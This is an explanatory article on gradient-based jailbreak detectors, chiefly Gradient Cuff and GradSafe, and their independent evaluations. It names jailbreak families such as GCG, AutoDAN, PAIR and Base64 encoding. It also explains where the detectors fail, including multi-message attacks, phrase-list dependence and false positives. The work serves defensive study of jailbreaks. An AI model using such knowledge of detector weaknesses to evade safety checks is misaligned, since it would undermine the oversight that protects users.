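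## Refusal loss and the detection of jailbreak prompts

Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, used the slope of a loss surface to detect jailbreak prompts, which get a language model to answer requests it should refuse. They replaced the classification loss with a measure of how often the model refuses, because a chat model doesn't sort its inputs into fixed classes.

### A loss made from refusals

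Chat models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a prompt on one try and answer it on the next. If $p(x)$ is the probability that the model refuses the prompt $x$, the refusal loss is

$$\phi(x) = 1 - p(x)$$

The refusal loss of a prompt is the probability that the model doesn't refuse it. It is near 0 for a harmful request that the model almost always refuses, and near 1 for an ordinary question.

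The detector estimates the refusal loss by sampling $N$ answers and calculating the fraction that do not contain a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". If three answers out of ten contain one, the estimate $f(x)$ is 0.7.

A jailbreak that always works has a refusal loss near 1, as an ordinary question does, so the value alone can't distinguish them. Similarly, the value of the predicted-label loss can't distinguish clean images from confidently misclassified ones. Hu and colleagues therefore plotted the average refusal loss around prompts along two random directions. It changed more steeply around jailbreak prompts than around harmless ones.

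### Estimating the slope from sampled answers

Counting phrases isn't a differentiable operation, so the detector can't compute an exact gradient. It estimates one by adding noise to the embeddings of the prompt's tokens. For the models in the main experiments, each embedding has 4,096 entries. The detector draws a random Gaussian vector $u_i$ of that length, multiplies it by $\mu = 0.02$ and adds the result to every token's embedding. It then samples new answers and measures how far the refusal loss has moved. With $P$ such vectors, the estimate is

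$$g(x) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \frac{f(x \oplus \mu u_i) - f(x)}{\mu}\, u_i$$

where $\oplus$ adds the vector to every token. (The paper prints the formula without the factor $1/P$, but its reported gradient lengths make sense only with it.)

The test has two stages:

1. Sample ten answers to the prompt. If $f(x)$ is below 0.5, meaning that the model refuses more than half the time, reject the prompt.
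2. Otherwise, estimate the gradient from ten noise vectors, with ten answers for each. If the gradient's length $\|g(x)\|$ exceeds a threshold, reject the prompt.

The defender uses harmless prompts to set the threshold so that the two stages together reject at most a chosen share of them (5% in the main tests). For a prompt that reaches the second stage, the model must generate 110 answers in total.

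### Results from 2024

Hu and colleagues tested two chat models with about seven billion parameters, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B-V1.5. They started from 100 harmful requests and applied six kinds of jailbreak. GCG searches for a suffix with the help of gradients, AutoDAN evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR and TAP use a second language model to rewrite the request. The other two encode the request in Base64 or translate it into another language. The table shows the share of prompts that the protected model refused:

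| Prompts | LLaMA-2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98.8% | 89.2% |
| AutoDAN | 84.2% | 49.2% |
| PAIR | 77.0% | 69.4% |
| TAP | 95.0% | 57.0% |
| Base64 | 80.2% | 100.0% |
| Translation | 94.6% | 81.1% |
| Average of the six attacks | 88.3% | 74.3% |
| Harmless prompts | 2.2% | 3.4% |

These rates count both the prompts that the detector caught and those that passed it but that the model then refused. Vicuna refused 23.3% of the jailbreak prompts without any defence. The first stage alone raised this to 29.6%, so most of the improvement on Vicuna came from the gradient test. On LLaMA-2, the first stage alone gave 69.8%, and the gradient test added 18.5 percentage points.

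Counting phrases also overstates how dangerous the attacks were. By that measure, 76.7% of the attacks on undefended Vicuna succeeded, but only 46.4% did when GPT-4 judged the answers. The detector reduced these rates to 25.7% and 13.0%, a similar relative improvement on both measures.

Attacks that took the detector into account roughly halved its refusal rate in the worst of six tests and changed it by at most about five percentage points in the others.

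Even when the model generated the 110 answers in parallel, the average running time on Vicuna rose from 0.41 to 4.59 seconds, and the memory needed rose from 26 to 42 gigabytes. Nearly all harmless prompts require this full computation because they reach the second stage.

### Geometry or uncertainty about refusing?

The length of the estimated gradient depends almost entirely on how much the refusal rate changes under noise. Random vectors in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another, and each is about 64 long. With ten of them, the formula reduces to

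$$\|g(x)\| \approx \frac{64}{0.02\,\sqrt{10}}\,\Delta \approx 1{,}012\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the typical (root-mean-square) change in the refusal rate. The thresholds were 131 for Vicuna and 429 for LLaMA-2, which correspond to changes of about 0.13 and 0.42. The second stage is therefore a noise test, much like the one that Yu, Hu and colleagues used on images.

This estimate of the gradient is crude. Hu and colleagues show that the error shrinks as the detector uses more answers and noise vectors, but ten directions out of 4,096 are very few. If the refusal loss were perfectly linear, the estimate would be about 20 times as long as the true gradient. The extra length doesn't harm the detector, because the defender sets the threshold on the same scale.

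The calculated gradient can also be large where the surface is flat. Suppose Vicuna refuses a prompt 20% of the time, with or without noise, so the surface around it is flat. An estimate from ten answers has a standard deviation of about 0.13, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard deviation of about 0.18. The calculated gradient would typically have a norm of about 180, which is above Vicuna's threshold. The detector would usually reject the prompt, only because Vicuna refuses it in some answers and not in others.

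On LLaMA-2, inconsistent refusals alone are rarely enough to get a prompt flagged. Even if the model refused half the time, sampling error would typically produce an estimated gradient with a length of only about 230, well below the threshold of 429.

The GCG measurements also show a real effect of noise. On Vicuna, three quarters of the GCG prompts had gradient lengths above 558, far more than indecision would normally produce. On LLaMA-2, the median was 1,013, the highest possible value. A prompt reaches this value only if its refusal rate changes from 0 to 1, or from 1 to 0, under every noise vector. At this ceiling, the estimate shows that the refusal rate changes completely within one noise step, but not how steep the surface is at the prompt itself. The published figures don't separate out prompts that the first stage would already have rejected.

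The detector thus measures both, in proportions that depend on the model. Hu and colleagues report gradient lengths only for GCG, so it isn't clear which matters more for the other five attacks. *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (2025) also describes jailbreak prompts as more sensitive to noise than harmless ones, but its comparison again uses GCG prompts on Vicuna.

Another experiment suggests that the noise helps. Hu and colleagues increased the total number of answers from 10 to 40 in two ways. Using more noise vectors raised the average refusal rate on jailbreak prompts by 13.7 points, while sampling more answers with a single noise vector raised it by only 2.6. A more direct test would sample all 110 answers from the unaltered prompt and reject it if the model refused more than a few times. If that worked nearly as well, measuring the slope would add little.

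### Why there may be no minimum

The idea that attacks end in places with a recognisable shape carries over poorly to jailbreaks.

Like the word-substitution attacks, GCG can only replace whole tokens, because tokens are discrete. It may get stuck at a prompt that no single replacement improves, even though the loss still slopes downwards in the embedding space around it. GCG also minimizes the cross-entropy loss of a compliant answer rather than the refusal loss. On the refusal-loss surface, a successful attack ends up on the same high plateau as harmless questions.

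Many jailbreaks do not use gradients. PAIR and TAP need only the model's replies, and Base64 encoding requires no search. Sheta and Masoudi (2026) point out in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* that ordinary users also write jailbreaks by hand, for example as role-play. Such prompts are not optimised towards a loss minimum.

Gradient Cuff nevertheless works on some of them. Another model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, refused 3% of Base64 requests on its own and 100% with the detector, although Hu and colleagues don't give a false-positive rate for this test. A simple explanation is that the model's tendency to refuse is unstable on unusual text. The detector can't be picking up a trace of gradient descent, because Base64 encoding doesn't use it.

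Jailbreak prompts also have no equivalent of the small box around a clean image, since a jailbreak may share hardly any words with the plain request. The harm lies in what the prompt asks for, so a detector could look for the harmful request and ignore its disguise.

### GradSafe and the gradient of "Sure"

In *GradSafe*, Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024) pair the incoming prompt with the answer "Sure" and compute the ordinary cross-entropy loss of that answer. The gradient of this loss with respect to the model's weights describes how training would change the model to make it comply. They found that the gradients for harmful prompts point in similar directions in certain parts of the network.

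To find those parts, they used only two harmful and two harmless prompts. They cut the gradient matrices of Llama-2 into about 2.5 million rows and columns. For each one, they compared two average cosine similarities with the mean harmful gradient, one for the harmful prompts and one for the harmless prompts. They kept the rows and columns where the first average exceeded the second by more than 1, which left 11.8% of the rows and 3.5% of the columns. The score for a new prompt $x$ is its average similarity to the stored harmful gradients:

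$$S(x) = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K} \cos\big(\nabla_{w_k} L(x, \text{"Sure"}),\; g_k\big)$$

Here $K$ is the set of rows and columns kept, $w_k$ contains the weights in row or column $k$, and $g_k$ is the corresponding stored gradient. The detector rejects prompts that score above 0.25.

Gradient Cuff measures how strongly the refusal rate changes with the input. GradSafe measures the direction of a gradient with respect to the model's weights, ignoring its length, and doesn't examine the shape of the input loss surface. It needs only one gradient computation, whereas Gradient Cuff samples up to 110 answers.

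Xie and colleagues suggest that harmful prompts produce similar gradients because making the model comply would mean undoing its safety training. Two of their tests support this, both on XSTest, which contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones designed to provoke unnecessary refusals. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which would be about 0.44 for random guessing. GradSafe scored 0.936 on the chat version of Llama-2 but only 0.574 on the version without safety training. Replacing "Sure" with "I'm sorry" gave 0.914, while replacing it with the neutral word "I" gave 0.687.

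At the chosen threshold, GradSafe detected 95% of the unsafe XSTest prompts. Its precision of 85.6% implies that it also flagged about 32 of the 250 safe ones, or 13%. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, it detected 66.7% of the unsafe prompts, and about a quarter of the prompts it flagged were safe. It had a higher area under the curve than Llama Guard, a model fine-tuned to detect unsafe text, on both datasets. But Xie and colleagues use "unsafe" and "jailbreak" interchangeably, and many of these prompts are undisguised harmful requests. The results are therefore weaker evidence that GradSafe detects disguised requests than the paper's title suggests.

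### Independent tests and newer models

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, compared Gradient Cuff and GradSafe on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with nine kinds of jailbreak. On average, Gradient Cuff let through 26.9% of the prompts and GradSafe 64.0%. Many of those prompts wouldn't have fooled the model anyway, so Wang and colleagues also counted how often an attack produced a harmful answer. That happened 23.7% of the time without a defence, 14.8% with Gradient Cuff and 22.4% with GradSafe. Gradient Cuff did worst on two attacks that spread a request over several messages, letting through 64.8% and 71.0%. It also rejected 8.3% of ordinary instructions from the AlpacaEval dataset, more than any other defence in the comparison.

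*SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a competing detector, reports very different results on the same model. For one of the multi-message attacks, ActorAttack, both studies used 600 prompts from the same dataset. Gradient Cuff let through 64.8% of them in the first study and 0.3% in the second. A stricter threshold in the second study might explain the difference, since Gradient Cuff also had a high false-positive rate there on several sets of harmless prompts. GradSafe hardly helped in either study. In the second, it lowered the average attack success rate from 9.98% to 9.80%.

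Zhang and colleagues also tested newer models. Gradient Cuff let through half of the jailbreak prompts on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and all of them on Qwen3.5-9B. The second result is odd because Qwen3.5-9B almost never gave a harmful answer. If it had refused using phrases on the detector's list, the first stage would have rejected nearly every prompt. It probably declined in other words or gave harmless answers without refusing. The detector would then count no refusals with or without noise, and the estimated gradient would be zero. If so, the failure has more to do with the list of phrases than with the loss surface, but a detector that depends on such a list needs checking on every new model.

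GradSafe also has problems in new settings. Sheta, Masoudi and their co-authors, who include one of GradSafe's designers, applied it to conversations with Llama 3.1 8B. They used 537 jailbreak conversations written by people and scored the user's messages in groups of up to three. GradSafe distinguished these from 183 harmless conversations written by another language model with an AUC of 0.98, but the AUC fell to 0.76 when 2,000 real conversations replaced the harmless set. A threshold that wrongly flagged 8.7% of the model-written conversations flagged 90.9% of the real ones.

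Scoring each message separately worked better, with an AUC of 0.81, but still caught only 50.8% of the jailbreaks at a 10% false-positive rate. Sheta and Masoudi think harmless messages dilute the signal when the detector scores them together with a harmful one. The signal also varied by attack and model. For 149 successful jailbreaks from an automated multi-message attack, the AUC was 0.50 for single messages, which is no better than chance. It was 0.31 for groups of three, which means the detector usually scored harmless conversations as more suspicious than the jailbreaks. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the AUC did not exceed 0.60 in any setting, even for jailbreaks written by people.

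Like the low rate of false alarms on artificial conversations, the earlier results may understate how often false alarms occur in real use. Hu and colleagues took their harmless prompts from real users, but first removed incomplete prompts, prompts that weren't instructions, and prompts that the source had marked as toxic. Real traffic contains many harmless prompts that look suspicious, and this filtering may have removed some of them.

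### From gradients to hidden layers

Some later detectors still use gradients. Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi call GradSafe's threshold brittle. In *Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (2026), they add "Sorry" as a second reference answer alongside "Sure" and report fewer false positives than with "Sure" alone. If the detector flags a prompt, the system sets the first tokens of the model's answer to steer it towards a safe reply.

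Other papers use different geometric measures. *Geometry-Guided Adversarial Prompt Detection via Curvature and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) applies to prompts the two measures in its title, which had been used on images. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) bases a defence on trajectories along a manifold, a kind of curved surface. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the activations in a model's earlier layers for a pattern linked to refusal. They found that it often persists even when a jailbreak has suppressed the signs of refusal at the end of the network. A detector based on this pattern wouldn't need to wait for the model to refuse in words.

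*What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) studies a different kind of uncertainty, that of Llama-3.1-8B's next-token predictions along a prompt. The average uncertainty only weakly separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts. How the uncertainty rose or fell along the prompt was more informative, especially in the middle layers, but this signal weakened in the final layer.
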